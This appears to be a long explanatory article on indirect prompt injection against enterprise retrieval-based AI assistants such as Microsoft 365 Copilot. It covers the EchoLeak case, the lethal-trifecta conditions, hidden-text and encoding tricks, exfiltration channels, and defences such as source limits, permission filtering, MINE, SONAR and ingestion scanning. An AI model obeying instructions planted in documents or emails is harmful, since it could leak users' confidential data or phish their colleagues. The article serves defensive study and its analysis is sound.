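# Limiting and monitoring what AI assistants read: source segmentation and scanning for injected instructions

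## How outside text reaches an AI assistant, and why it can act as an instruction

An enterprise AI assistant answers questions and carries out office tasks by combining a large language model with a company's own documents. The model's training did not include last week's contract or this morning's email, so the assistant first looks up relevant text and passes it to the model with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, a name from a 2020 research paper, and vendors often call it grounding. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and Teams, is a widely used example. According to a Microsoft help page current on 30 September 2026, Copilot may draw on emails, files, chats, meetings, the public web, anything the user attaches to a question, and stored preferences about the user.

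Most of this is unstructured data, meaning free text and documents rather than database fields of fixed type. Unlike a field that accepts only dates, an email can contain any sentence, and people outside a company write much of its email. Some of them may include sentences meant for the assistant rather than the recipient.

### From the source to the model

Halvard Pumps is an invented manufacturer of industrial pumps. A bearings supplier uploads a price list, a PDF of about forty pages, to a folder on Halvard's shared drive. Two weeks later, a buyer at Halvard asks the assistant which bearings have become more expensive. The text of the file reaches the model through the ingestion pipeline, which has six steps: connect, extract, split, index, retrieve and assemble.

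The connector is the software link through which the assistant reads the drive. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* (April 2026 version) reports over 100 ready-made connectors for Copilot, including ones for Google Drive, Salesforce and Zendesk. Such a connector brings over each item's content, some metadata such as its title and web address, and an access control list, which names the people who may open the item in the original system.

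An extractor then recovers the text from the file. A PDF describes how a page should look, but the extractor keeps the characters and drops most of the appearance, so it can pick up characters that no human reader would notice. Microsoft's (2025) account of its own defences mentions white text on a white background and non-printing characters as ways to hide text from the user. The same account points out that a plain text file can carry an attack just as well, so an attacker needs neither hidden text nor a special file format.

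The pipeline then splits the text into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as units, because forty pages of prices would leave little room for anything else in the model's input. Some systems split the text after a fixed number of characters, others at paragraphs or headings. Smaller chunks make the search more precise but include less of the surrounding text. A chunk from page nine of the price list may contain a paragraph of ordinary prose with no sign that a supplier wrote it, unless the pipeline labels every chunk with its source.

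For the index, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The assistant later turns the question into a vector too and looks for the nearest chunks, so it can match a question about bearings that "became more expensive" to a passage headed "revised tariffs". Copilot combines this with ordinary keyword search. In documentation of May 2026, Microsoft states that Copilot's index takes in new files on shared sites daily and immediately picks up changes to files it already holds. The indexed text of a file can therefore change after somebody has checked it.

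Some sources bypass the index. With a synced connector, the pipeline copies the content in advance and searches its own copy. With a live fetch, which Microsoft calls a federated connector, the content stays in the source system and the assistant queries it when the user asks a question, as Microsoft explained in June 2026. Federated connectors use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic started. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes it as giving language models a common interface to outside data and tools. Federated connectors left preview in late April 2026, according to the Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The choice of connector affects security as well as freshness. A company can inspect or delete a synced copy before anyone asks about it, but text from a live fetch arrives seconds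 before the model uses it, and the source may return something else the next time.

Retrieval starts when the buyer types the question. The assistant searches the index, discards what the buyer has no right to open (permission filtering) and keeps the best matches. According to Microsoft's connector documentation, Microsoft's search ranks external and internal results equally, by how well they match the query, how fresh they are and the user's context. "External" here means content from systems other than Microsoft 365, which may well be the company's own sales records. But a customer's complaint in a ticketing system also comes from outside the company, and it is ranked by the same criteria as a memo from the finance director. An outsider who wants the assistant to find a document only needs to write about something employees ask about.

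In the last step, the assistant assembles the context, which is all the text the model has when it produces an answer or an action. The context consists of the developer's standing instructions, the buyer's question, the retrieved chunks, and perhaps earlier turns of the conversation and notes from previous sessions. Microsoft describes the same sequence in an undated overview of Copilot's architecture. Copilot takes the user's prompt, adds what it finds in the organisation's data, sends the enlarged prompt to the language model and returns the response.

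### Why a sentence in a document can act as a command

The model receives the context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train today's models to follow instructions in plain language, so office workers can get a summary without writing a program. But the buyer's request and the supplier's paragraph are both in plain language, and they arrive in the same sequence. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, writes in a June 2025 blog post, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, that a model cannot reliably weigh instructions by their source because everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

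He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally dependable separation. A developer can put marks around the retrieved document and tell the model to obey nothing between them. Microsoft reports that instructions of this sort make injection less likely, but they don't rule it out, because the marks and the warning are tokens in the same sequence as the document.

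Models can distinguish user input from external content, but not "reliably", to use Willison's word. Microsoft's guidance for developers, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, refers to the AI's "inability to distinguish between user input and external content", which is too strong if taken literally. If models could never make the distinction, the marks and warnings would have no effect. A model may treat the supplier's paragraph as data nearly every time and still fail often enough to matter to a company whose assistant reads thousands of outside messages a day.

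Stripping commands out of documents would not help either, even if a program could do it perfectly, because office documents are full of legitimate ones. The bearing supplier may write "please use the March prices and discard the January sheet", and the buyer would want the assistant to take that into account. Microsoft pointed out in 2025 that the only reason to give a model any text is to influence what it produces. Whether that influence is wanted depends on whether the writer is entitled to direct the assistant in that matter, which often cannot be determined from the wording of the sentence.

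Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions to the model in content it reads, rather than typing them in as its user. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines it similarly and adds that the text enters the prompt later, "through application logic", which means the assistant's own pipeline inserts it. The attacker it describes controls a webpage, a PDF, an email, a ticket or a code repository, and needs no account with the victim and no password. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, where a user persuades a model to produce something its maker forbids. In his experience, developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection because they see no harm in a chatbot that embarrasses its vendor, although the victim of an indirect injection is the user.

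### What an attacker needs in order to steal data

An injection that succeeds may still do nothing much. If the assistant can only write a summary on the buyer's screen, the supplier has perhaps spoiled a summary. Willison's post of June 2025 gives the conditions under which the attacker can walk away with data, and he calls the combination the lethal trifecta:

- the assistant has access to private data;
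- it takes in untrusted content, that is, text or images that an attacker may control;
- it has an outbound channel, some way for information to leave the environment it works in.

Each condition describes a feature that customers want. An assistant needs private data to answer questions about the company and outside content to help with the mail. The outbound channel is the least visible of the three and the hardest to close completely. Willison calls the possible ways to send data out "almost limitless". Microsoft's list of demonstrated channels includes images that the user's browser loads from an outside server, links that the user clicks, and tools that write to public places. It also includes covert channels, in which an outside observer learns one bit of information from whether the assistant used a particular tool.

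His post lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft in commercial products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Slack, Anthropic and others, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel, which suggests this was the easiest place for them to act. After such a fix, the model could still treat a document's text as an instruction, but it could no longer send the stolen data out.

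Removing any one of the conditions stops theft but not every harm, and Willison does not claim otherwise. Microsoft describes an assistant that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues from the user's own address, which requires no secret data. In another post, Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks a button on a blog post that promises an AI summary, which lets the page influence the assistant. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers and commits millions based on its recommendation. The company gets bad advice even though none of its data leaves.

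### Who may see a document, and whose text may steer the assistant

Product descriptions tend to confuse confidentiality, which is about who may see a document, with integrity, which is about whose text may steer the assistant. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list them as distinct objectives. They define confidentiality as preventing unauthorised disclosure, and integrity as the correctness of the model's behaviour, its retrieved context, its actions through tools and its stored memories.

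How secret a document is does not determine how much influence it should have over the assistant. Everyone at Halvard may open the bearing supplier's price list, but the supplier should have no say in what the assistant does. Very few people may see the payroll file, yet Halvard's own staff wrote all of it and nobody has reason to fear an instruction in it. A single scale from "sensitive" to "harmless" would guard the payroll file more closely than the price list, even though the price list carries the greater risk of injection.

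Permission filtering protects secrecy but does nothing for integrity. Microsoft says Copilot uses only work content that the user is already authorised to access. This restriction also usefully limits what an attacker can get, because a hijacked assistant can reach only what its user can reach. But an outsider's email to the buyer passes the filter, as it should, because the buyer has every right to open it. The access control list attached to each item records who may read the text, but not whether its writer has any authority over the assistant.

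A failure of the second aim can cause the first to fail too. Text from someone with no authority can steer the assistant into using its user's legitimate access to fetch information and pass it on.

### EchoLeak

The best-known case, which involved every stage of the pipeline, is a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at the start-up Aim Security named EchoLeak and reported to Microsoft in January 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10, or critical.

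In the EchoLeak attack, an attacker emails an employee whose mailbox is one of the sources Copilot searches. The employee never needs to open the message. When the employee later asks Copilot about a subject the email mentions, retrieval finds the email relevant and places it in the context beside internal material. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives staff onboarding and leave of absence as examples of such subjects. The model treats the email's text as instructions, picks out sensitive information from the context, and sends it to a server the attacker controls. All three of Willison's conditions were present, as Willison (2025) himself noted on 11 June in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

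The press called it a "zero-click" attack, which is accurate in that nobody had to click on anything in the email. Accounts differ on what triggered it. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot scanning the mail in the background and acting on the message, while SecurityWeek says the employee's own question triggered the attack. The second version fits better with how retrieval works. It also makes the attack slower and less certain than "zero-click" may suggest, since the attacker has to wait for somebody to ask about a relevant topic. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attack could have exposed everything Copilot had access to, including chat histories, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams conversations, and that the default configuration had left most organisations at risk.

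Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw. It attempted a fix in April, found further problems around the flaw in May, and had finished by 11 June 2025, when Aim published its findings. The change was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's spokesperson told reporters that the company had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence, but did not say which step of the path it had changed. Microsoft stated that it had dealt with the problem before it affected customers, and Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, knew of no evidence that anybody had been a target. This is reassuring, but Gruss also told Goldman that Copilot would hide the source of the instructions so that the user could not trace what had happened. A user who had been attacked would therefore have had little to report.

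Gruss attributed the underlying fault to the design of assistants, which use trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'". If he is right, fixing one path leaves the others open. A second Copilot flaw, which appeared in October 2025, may be an example. Its official description and severity score were nearly the same and the same, respectively, as EchoLeak's, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists it as fixed and not exploited. The official description is a single sentence that doesn't give the mechanism, so it doesn't show whether the two flaws work the same way.

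### Six sources at Halvard Pumps

Halvard's assistant reads from six sources, including the shared drive. They differ in who can put text into them and in how the text arrives.

| Source | Who can write in it | How its text reaches the context |
|---|---|---|
| Outside email | Anyone who has an employee's address | Index of the user's mailbox |
| Internal email | Employees, who also forward and quote messages from outside | Index of the user's mailbox |
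| Shared drive | Employees, and suppliers who upload price lists and data sheets | Synced index |
| Support tickets | Customers, through a web form, and support staff | Synced index |
| Public web | Anyone | Live fetch |
| Assistant memory | The assistant, which stores notes in one session and reads them in later ones | Loaded into later sessions |

Only outside email and the public web obviously come from outside Halvard. The shared drive and the tickets mix Halvard's own text with other people's. Forwarded messages can bring outside text into internal email, which otherwise looks safe. Outside text can also affect the assistant's memory, which looks safest because no outsider can write to it directly. The assistant may have made its notes while reading something an outsider wrote, as in Microsoft's example of the fictional finance chief.

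The assistant can also draft and send email, open web pages, show links in its answers and save files to the shared drive, including the folders that suppliers can open. Users ask it, for example, to compare bearing suppliers before a contract renewal, using mail, the drive, the web and Halvard's confidential cost figures. They also ask it to reply to a customer's ticket, taking earlier repairs into account. Ordinary requests like these meet all three conditions for data theft: the assistant needs text that outsiders wrote, it needs text that outsiders must not see, and it has several ways to send information out.

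A company in this position has three options, which it can combine. It can limit which sources the assistant reads, for instance by keeping outside email from it, so that outsiders' text never enters its context. It can let the assistant read everything but use a rule set or a second model to look for injected instructions and block them. Or it can accept, as Microsoft advises developers to do, that some injections will succeed, and limit their effects. One way to do this is information-flow control, which labels data by trust and secrecy and blocks actions that the labels don't allow.

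## The case for limiting which sources the assistant may read

A model cannot follow an instruction that never reaches its context. If Halvard's assistant does not read outside email, a hostile message in the buyer's inbox cannot affect its answers. Ordinary software can also enforce the limit. A program can exclude a message by checking the sender's domain, or a file by checking the folder it came from, and it gives the same result every time. Because the program doesn't have to understand the text, an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing it.

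Microsoft has made this argument to its own customers. Ferreira (2025), in *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365)*, reproduced an April 2025 roadmap item in which Microsoft planned to let administrators control which emails Copilot may summarise. Microsoft called this "deterministic protection" against injection from unfamiliar domains. A deterministic rule always treats the same email the same way, which nobody can promise when a language model makes the judgement.

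Arceo and Narsing (2026), two engineers at Red Hat, the open-source software company, reach a similar position in *Securing the Agent*. They assume that the model may leak anything it receives, and conclude that isolation "must be enforced before context construction". They are mainly concerned with secrecy between customers who share one system, and much less with instructions from outsiders. But their reasoning applies to those instructions too, because if a company can't rely on the model to handle a text properly, it should deal with the text before the model gets it.

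The guarantee covers only text that the assistant never reads, even as a copy in forwarded mail or in its own memory. The protection therefore depends on where the company sets the limit, which can apply to anything from a whole system to a single sentence.

### Switching off connectors and excluding documents

The coarsest limit is to leave a source unconnected. If Halvard never connects its ticketing system, customers' text can't reach the assistant through it. A company can do this consistently with an allowlist, a list of the only sources the assistant may read. New sources then stay blocked until an administrator approves them. A blocklist allows new sources by default, so it fails whenever nobody remembers to update it.

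Some products switch a source off for a single request. Microsoft's April 2026 documentation for Purview, its set of data protection tools, describes a preview data loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from searching the web when the user's prompt contains sensitive data, such as a credit card number. Microsoft intends the rule to keep that data from the search provider, but it also keeps web pages out of Copilot's answer. The rule checks only what the user typed, so a card number in a retrieved file would not trigger it.

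A company can also exclude documents by sensitivity label, a tag such as "Public" or "Highly Confidential" that staff or software attach to a file or email. In Microsoft's example, a company bars Copilot from processing anything labeled "Highly Confidential" or "Personal". Copilot may still list such an item in its citations but does not use the content. The rule covers emails sent since 1 January 2025 and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's two file stores. It does not cover calendar invitations and cannot be applied to files that users upload directly into the prompt.

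These labels usually record how secret a document is, so the rule blocks Halvard's payroll file but lets the assistant read the supplier's price list. This still gives some defence against theft, because it keeps private data, one of Willison's three conditions, away from the assistant. To exclude text by its origin, Halvard would need a label for documents written by outsiders, and someone would have to apply it correctly to every file.

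### Microsoft's rule for outside email

A newer Purview rule does sort by origin. It stops Copilot from using email from outside the company, and Microsoft cites the risk of prompt injection as a reason for the rule in a June 2026 copy of its documentation. When a message arrives, the rule compares the sender's domain with the company's accepted domains, the ones it has registered as its own. If the domain doesn't match, Copilot may not draw on the email, summarise it or cite it. The rule does not inspect the message body. The user can still open the email in Outlook, and when Copilot leaves something out, it tells the user that a company policy excluded some content.

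This rule would have kept the EchoLeak email out of Copilot's context, provided the email came straight from an outside address. But the rule is off by default, and it was still in preview in November 2026. In the notice updated on 6 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) says that general release will begin in early June 2027 and finish by the end of that month. Copies of the announcement give different dates because Microsoft has moved the release several times. The date was July 2026 in Microsoft's May 2026 roadmap and late January 2027 by mid-July, and Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* gives February 2027.

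*DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, describes an independent test of the preview. With the rule switched on, Copilot could not find a message from Google that was in the tester's inbox. The rule also hid mail that had arrived before the rule was created, so users may suddenly get a different answer to a question they have asked before. The article reports one serious flaw in how the rule defines external mail. Microsoft lets a group of companies link up to five separate Microsoft 365 environments that trust each other, but the rule still treats mail from a sister company as external.

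He suggests applying the rule only to people whom attackers are likely to target, such as executives, using an administrative unit (a named group of accounts). But Microsoft's documentation lists administrative units as unsupported for Copilot rules, so an administrator who wants a partial rollout should test it first.

Because the domain test is so simple, it also leaves gaps. If a colleague at Halvard forwards a supplier's email to the buyer, the forwarded copy passes the test as Microsoft describes it, because the sender's domain is Halvard's own. A message from a colleague's account that an attacker has taken over also passes. The test doesn't apply to a PDF that the supplier uploads to the shared drive, because the PDF isn't an email.

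### Separate stores, sessions and agents

Halvard could instead keep all its sources but segment them, which means holding them in separate stores, sessions or agents so that their text does not end up in one context. One session might read suppliers' emails and the web but not cost figures, while another might read the cost figures but nothing written by outsiders. An instruction in a supplier's email could still distort the first session's summary, but it could not make that session leak the cost figures.

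The separation has to last for the whole conversation. Arceo and Narsing warn about context that builds up over several turns, because an assistant may check permissions only when it first retrieves a document and then keep the text in the conversation. Separated sources can mix in the same way. If the buyer opens a supplier's email in the morning and asks about margins in the same chat after lunch, the context contains both the email and the margin data, even though each request on its own followed the rules. Halvard would have to start a new session whenever the task moves from one group of sources to the other.

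Anything that passes between sessions can undo the separation. If the first session writes a free-text summary for the second to read, the summary may include a sentence from the supplier. A buyer can avoid this problem by reading the summary and typing just the three prices into the second session.

Arceo and Narsing describe companies that build a separate search index, model and set of tools for each customer or department. This is expensive because the cost rises with the number of groups, even if some groups hardly use the system. Arceo and Narsing prefer to separate the data and share the models, so that a company with *N* groups and *M* models runs *M* models instead of *N* × *M*. They argue that a shared model is safe as long as each request includes only permitted text.

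### Three ways to enforce document permissions

Permission filtering draws a finer line, because it decides document by document and person by person. Without it, the best match for a question may be a file that the person asking has no right to open. Arceo and Narsing state the remedy as a condition with two parts. For a question *q* from user *u*, the search may return a document *d* only if

relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit,

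where θ is the threshold for a good match and P is the company's access policy. Engineers enforce the second part in three ways.

| Method | At query time | How it fails | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata filter in the query | The database searches only chunks whose tags match the user's rights | A tag is wrong or out of date, or a programmer omits the filter | Little time, but the database must be able to filter while it searches |
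| Separate namespace for each boundary | The system picks the user's own partition of the index and searches all of it | The system picks the wrong partition, or someone filed the document in the wrong one | More partitions to run, and copies of any document that several groups share |
| Filter after retrieval | The database returns the best matches from everything, and the application discards what the user may not open | A bug in the application lets a document through, or too few permitted results are left | Useful answers, as the index grows |

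Arceo and Narsing tested a filter on three fictitious departments with 100 documents each, using 300 queries in which a member of one department asked for another's documents. Without the filter, 98 to 100% of these queries returned something forbidden, and with it none did. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took three to seven seconds to write an answer. Arceo and Narsing also insist that the check run on the server, because if the user's own program performs it, someone can skip it by tampering with that program.

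Filtering after retrieval also prevented leaks, but it made the search miss nearly all relevant items in a large index. Arceo and Narsing measured Recall@5, the share of relevant items that appear among the first five results. It fell from 1.000 in an index of 100 chunks to 0.002 in an index of 50,000. The database had filled its list of best matches with other departments' chunks, and the filter then removed nearly all of them. A database that filters during the search avoids this, because forbidden chunks never take up places in the list.

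*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, presents late filtering as a danger to secrecy as well. It cites a study in which this method exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. That is hard to reconcile with Arceo and Narsing's result of no leaks. The two studies may have counted leaks at different points, one when the database returned its list and the other after the filter had run. If so, the safety of late filtering depends on everything that handles the unfiltered list before the filter runs, such as a cache or a log.

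Liu and colleagues also report that security rules in the database engine reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. This result comes from *Beyond Similarity Search*, in which Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated bugs in an application's filter, and two of the 1,000 queries leaked. The 0.2% therefore reflects the bugs they chose to simulate and is not a rate from real companies. Both designs they compared ran on PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

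The survey uses the term "row-level security", which in PostgreSQL means a rule that an administrator attaches to a table and the database then applies to every query. Budigi and Sirigiri argue that with their design nobody can forget the filter. But the query they print contains the customer's identity as an ordinary search condition, which a programmer writes and could leave out. Their claim would fit a rule attached to the table better. Such a rule is preferable because it doesn't depend on each programmer's memory, though the simulation did not test that advantage.

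There is better evidence for keeping the permission decision simple. Liu and colleagues describe a filter that uses AI to infer a user's role and what that role may see. Over 389 queries, it scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines missed items and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, while a plain fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. This supports the claim that ordinary software is the right tool, at least where a company already has reliable records of who may open what.

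### Answers that several people will see

Ordinary permission filtering checks the person who asks. Suppose Halvard's finance director asks the assistant about the bearing budget in a group chat with two engineers and a supplier's representative. The director has access to the cost file, so the filter lets the assistant use it, and the assistant posts the margins where the supplier can read them, even though nobody has attacked the system.

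Participant-aware access control closes this gap by checking the permissions of everyone who will see the output. A document may enter the context only if P(*u*, *d*) = permit for every person *u* in the audience. The assistant in the group chat could then use only documents that the director, the engineers and the supplier's representative may all open. The same rule applies to meeting notes sent to all attendees and to documents the assistant writes into a shared folder.

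The permitted material shrinks with each additional person, and a single outsider can reduce it to almost nothing. If a new member joins the chat and can scroll back, they can read answers written for a smaller audience, so the system has to hide the history or check it again. Another problem, which Arceo and Narsing describe for tools in general, arises when the assistant works with its own account. The account may have wider rights than anyone in the chat, so a check against the account's rights can let through material that nobody there is allowed to read.

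This kind of check also helps somewhat against injection. When the assistant drafts a reply to a customer's ticket, the customer is part of the audience, so the cost file stays out of the context and an instruction hidden in the ticket cannot extract it. This works only if the system knows all the recipients before it retrieves anything, because the check doesn't cover anyone the assistant adds later.

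### Why permissions alone do not stop an injection

Consider an attacker who emails Halvard's buyer about bearing prices and includes an instruction to the assistant. The buyer later asks how this year's offers compare with Halvard's own costs. The search finds the email and the confidential cost file, and the permission filter checks each of them:

- The buyer received the email, so she may open it.
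- The buyer works with the cost file, so she may open that as well.

Both permission checks pass, as they should. The assistant's context now contains both the secret and an instruction to steal it, even though every permission in the company is correct.

Arceo and Narsing tested their filter against prompt injection, and it blocked all 90 attempts, whereas 62 to 80% succeeded without it. In these attempts, the attacker was a user who typed a hostile request to obtain another department's documents. The filter stopped them because no request changes what a user may open. The test did not include hostile text inside a document that the user was entitled to read. Their conclusion that the defence resists prompt injection whatever the model does is correct for hostile requests typed by users, but it does not extend to hostile text in documents those users may read.

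Writing about copyright, Liu and colleagues similarly note that a system that never retrieves a document for an unauthorised user may still misuse it when serving an authorised one. The victim of an indirect injection is also an authorised user, and an executive's access rights may cover most of the company's documents.

### Selecting only the passages that bear on the question

The most fine-grained limit removes individual sentences from a permitted document. The assistant may need only two lines of a forty-page document, and the remaining text can only do harm. *MINE*, a November 2026 paper by Phan, Pham and Nguyen of the chip maker Qualcomm's AI research group, turns this into a defence. The method keeps the passages that best fit the user's question and drops the rest, on the assumption that an injected instruction will usually be about something else. It does not try to recognise attacks.

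MINE works on the text that the search has already retrieved. It first cuts this text at sentence boundaries into spans of at least 50 characters. It then turns the question and each span into vectors, as the index does with chunks. For any set of spans *C*, MINE calculates a score:

score(*C*) = −½ log(1 − *s*²) − α · Var(*C*).

Here *s* is the similarity between the question's vector and the average vector of the set. The first term estimates the mutual information between the set and the question, or how much they have in common. It grows faster than *s*. For example, when *s* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the term rises from 0.22 to 0.51. Var(*C*) measures how far the spans lie from their average, so an outlier lowers the set's score. Phan and colleagues set α, the weight of this penalty, to 0.4.

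Trying every possible set would take too long, since *n* spans form 2ⁿ sets. MINE therefore starts with equal weights for all spans and adjusts them in 20 small steps, each of which raises the score. It keeps the heaviest spans (five for short texts, forty for long ones), puts the heaviest first and instructs the model to answer from these alone.

Phan and colleagues tested MINE on three open models with factual questions, and planted instructions in the texts in five styles. With short texts, the attacker succeeded in at most 1.15% of cases for any combination of model and style. With long texts, which averaged 4,032 words, the maximum was 3.31%. Without a defence, the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, followed the planted instruction in 70% of cases with short texts. On harmless texts, this model answered 92.22% of questions correctly with MINE and 92.51% without it.

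The penalty for outliers mattered a good deal. When Phan and colleagues ranked the spans only by similarity to the question and kept the top five, attacks on the same model succeeded in 7.64% of cases, compared with 0.55% for MINE. Ordinary relevance ranking, which every retrieval system already does in some form, is thus a weaker defence than MINE.

Phan and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of MINE and its settings. Attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model then succeeded in 4.76% of short cases and 23.20% of long ones, and accuracy on the long texts fell to 65.13%. They call MINE the only usable defence under these conditions, and its rivals did do worse. One rival, a detector that other researchers had trained on known attacks, blocked every attack on the long texts, but the model then gave only 23.20% correct answers. Still, MINE's failure in nearly one in four long cases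 is far too much for an assistant that can send email. An attacker who learns how the filter works can partly control how relevant a sentence is, but that knowledge doesn't change the sender's domain.

Office work also differs from the test in ways that probably make MINE less effective. Each test question was answered by one particular sentence in continuous prose, whereas no single sentence answers "Summarise my inbox", and almost any email is relevant to it. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their method of cutting text suits well-punctuated prose and may not isolate an injection in code or in tables, which make up most of a bearing supplier's price list. An attacker who wants the search to find their email also already has a reason to write about what employees ask.

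In a separate test, the attacker tried to make an assistant use a tool the attacker had chosen. On the Llama model, MINE lowered the attack's success rate from 96.50% to 2.06%, but it also lowered the share of runs in which the assistant kept to the required format, from 98.80% to 90.20%.

### Limits that Halvard could set

Halvard's administrators would do best to set limits by task, because no single list of sources suits everything the assistant does. Questions about leave or expenses need only the personnel department's pages. An allowlist with only that source keeps out all text written by outsiders, as long as they can't edit the pages and nobody pastes their emails into them. For these questions, the argument for limiting sources is as strong as its advocates say, and Halvard gives up very little by limiting them.

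The supplier comparison is harder because it needs both outside offers and cost figures that outsiders must not see. Halvard could split it into two sessions. In the first, the assistant would read the suppliers' folder, their emails and the web, with no access to internal costs. The buyer would check the prices it finds and enter them in a second session, where the assistant would read the cost figures and no outside text. She could no longer get the comparison by asking a single question. The assistant should also store no notes during the first session, because they could carry a supplier's text into the second.

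If Halvard used Copilot, the Purview rule would hide the suppliers' direct emails from both sessions, which would restrict the first session too much. The second session could still read emails that colleagues forward and PDFs on the shared drive. Halvard would have to move the suppliers' upload folder out of the general index, ideally into its own store, and treat forwarded mail as a remaining risk.

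For the ticket reply, the administrators can block the assistant's access to the web, the payroll file and the cost figures, and let it see only records that the customer may also see. The assistant still has to read the ticket itself to answer the customer.

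## The case for reading widely and scanning what comes in

Halvard's buyer can ask for a supplier comparison in a single question because her assistant reads the same sources she does. If the company blocks the assistant from reading outside mail, she has to work in two sessions and retype the prices from one into the other. Nearly all the blocked mail is harmless, such as price lists, delivery dates, or a notice that a supplier closes in August. Halvard could instead keep every source connected, scan each item for injected instructions, and remove the rare item that contains them.

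Companies already handle email this way. They know that some of it is phishing, and they filter it instead of refusing all mail from strangers. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) reports that Gmail's existing filters block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware. Scanning also covers gaps that source limits leave open, such as a supplier's message that a colleague forwards, because a scanner examines the text however it arrived.

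The comparison with spam is imperfect, because an employee may still recognise and delete a phishing email that gets past the filter, while an injection that gets past goes straight to a model that may follow it. None of the large vendors presents scanning as sufficient. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that detecting indirect injection with certainty was still an open research problem. The vendors therefore also mark outside text before the model receives it and train the model to ignore instructions in it.

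### Converting files to the text the model receives

A scanner has to examine the same text the model reads. A Word file may contain comments and tracked changes, a PDF may contain white letters on a white page, and a connector adds metadata such as the title. If the scanner checks only the visible page while the extractor sends every character to the index, the scanner will miss instructions an attacker has hidden elsewhere in the file. The pipeline can either give the scanner everything the extractor keeps or discard whatever a human reader couldn't see and index only the rest.

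*Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*, an undated post on the security blog of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, proposes a design that discards hidden text. The pipeline converts each file to PDF, renders the pages as images and runs optical character recognition (OCR) on them. OCR recovers only text that is visible in the images, so white letters on a white background disappear, along with macros, scripts and embedded files. The pipeline saves the result as plain text and indexes that instead of the original.

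OCR works well against hidden text but does not stop instructions in a visible paragraph. It also discards the evidence that a supplier's file had hidden text in it. A company could extract the text with both OCR and an ordinary extractor and compare the results, since a sentence that only the ordinary extractor finds was probably invisible on the page. Language is another limit. AWS lists English, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese for its OCR service, so a data sheet in Polish would need a different tool.

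AWS adds a check for encoded text, such as base64, which writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A language detector recognises ordinary prose with high confidence, and encoded strings lower that confidence. If it falls below a threshold (AWS suggests 85%), a language model decodes the text before the next check. Halvard's price lists are largely part numbers, so they would probably fall below that threshold quite often.

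### Scanning before anyone asks a question

A slow, thorough scan fits best before indexing, when nobody is waiting for an answer. The scanner can use the whole document and the record of who uploaded it, and one scan serves every later question. In AWS's workflow, a new file in the upload folder triggers the language check and then a classifier, a small model that sorts documents into suspicious and unsuspicious. Suspicious documents go to a separate store for human review. AWS's steps don't remove the original from the upload folder, so a company that copies the design must make sure the original isn't indexed during the review.

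Email can be scanned even earlier. Microsoft Defender for Office 365, a mail filter, now checks messages for injected instructions before they reach the mailbox. According to Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice first published on 9 July, Defender classes messages that contain them as "High Confidence Phish" and quarantines them. The check is on by default for customers with a Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5 licence. In September, Microsoft moved the check's general release to early October 2026. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft*, reported on 26 November that Defender had caught almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks, by Microsoft's own count.

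Shared mailboxes are easy to overlook, but Copilot can read any that its user has access to, and anyone can send mail to an address for orders or enquiries. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) therefore recommends a Plan 2 licence for every shared mailbox that receives outside mail. The article also describes one advantage of Microsoft's rule for outside email over Defender, which is that the rule applies retrospectively.

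A scan run when documents are indexed can't take into account the user's question, which passages will later appear together, or which tools the assistant will have. It also misses live fetches, which bypass the index.

### Scanning again at retrieval

Once the question is known, the pipeline can test whether a sentence is related to it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses this idea in a scanner called SONAR, which splits the retrieved text into sentences and estimates whether each one follows from the trusted request, contradicts it or is neutral. SONAR then picks out "seed" sentences, which either differ sharply from the text around them or read like free-standing commands. Because an injection often runs over several sentences, SONAR adds suspicious neighbours to each seed and deletes the whole block. Qualcomm's MINE also uses the question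 but, unlike SONAR, does not try to identify the attack itself.

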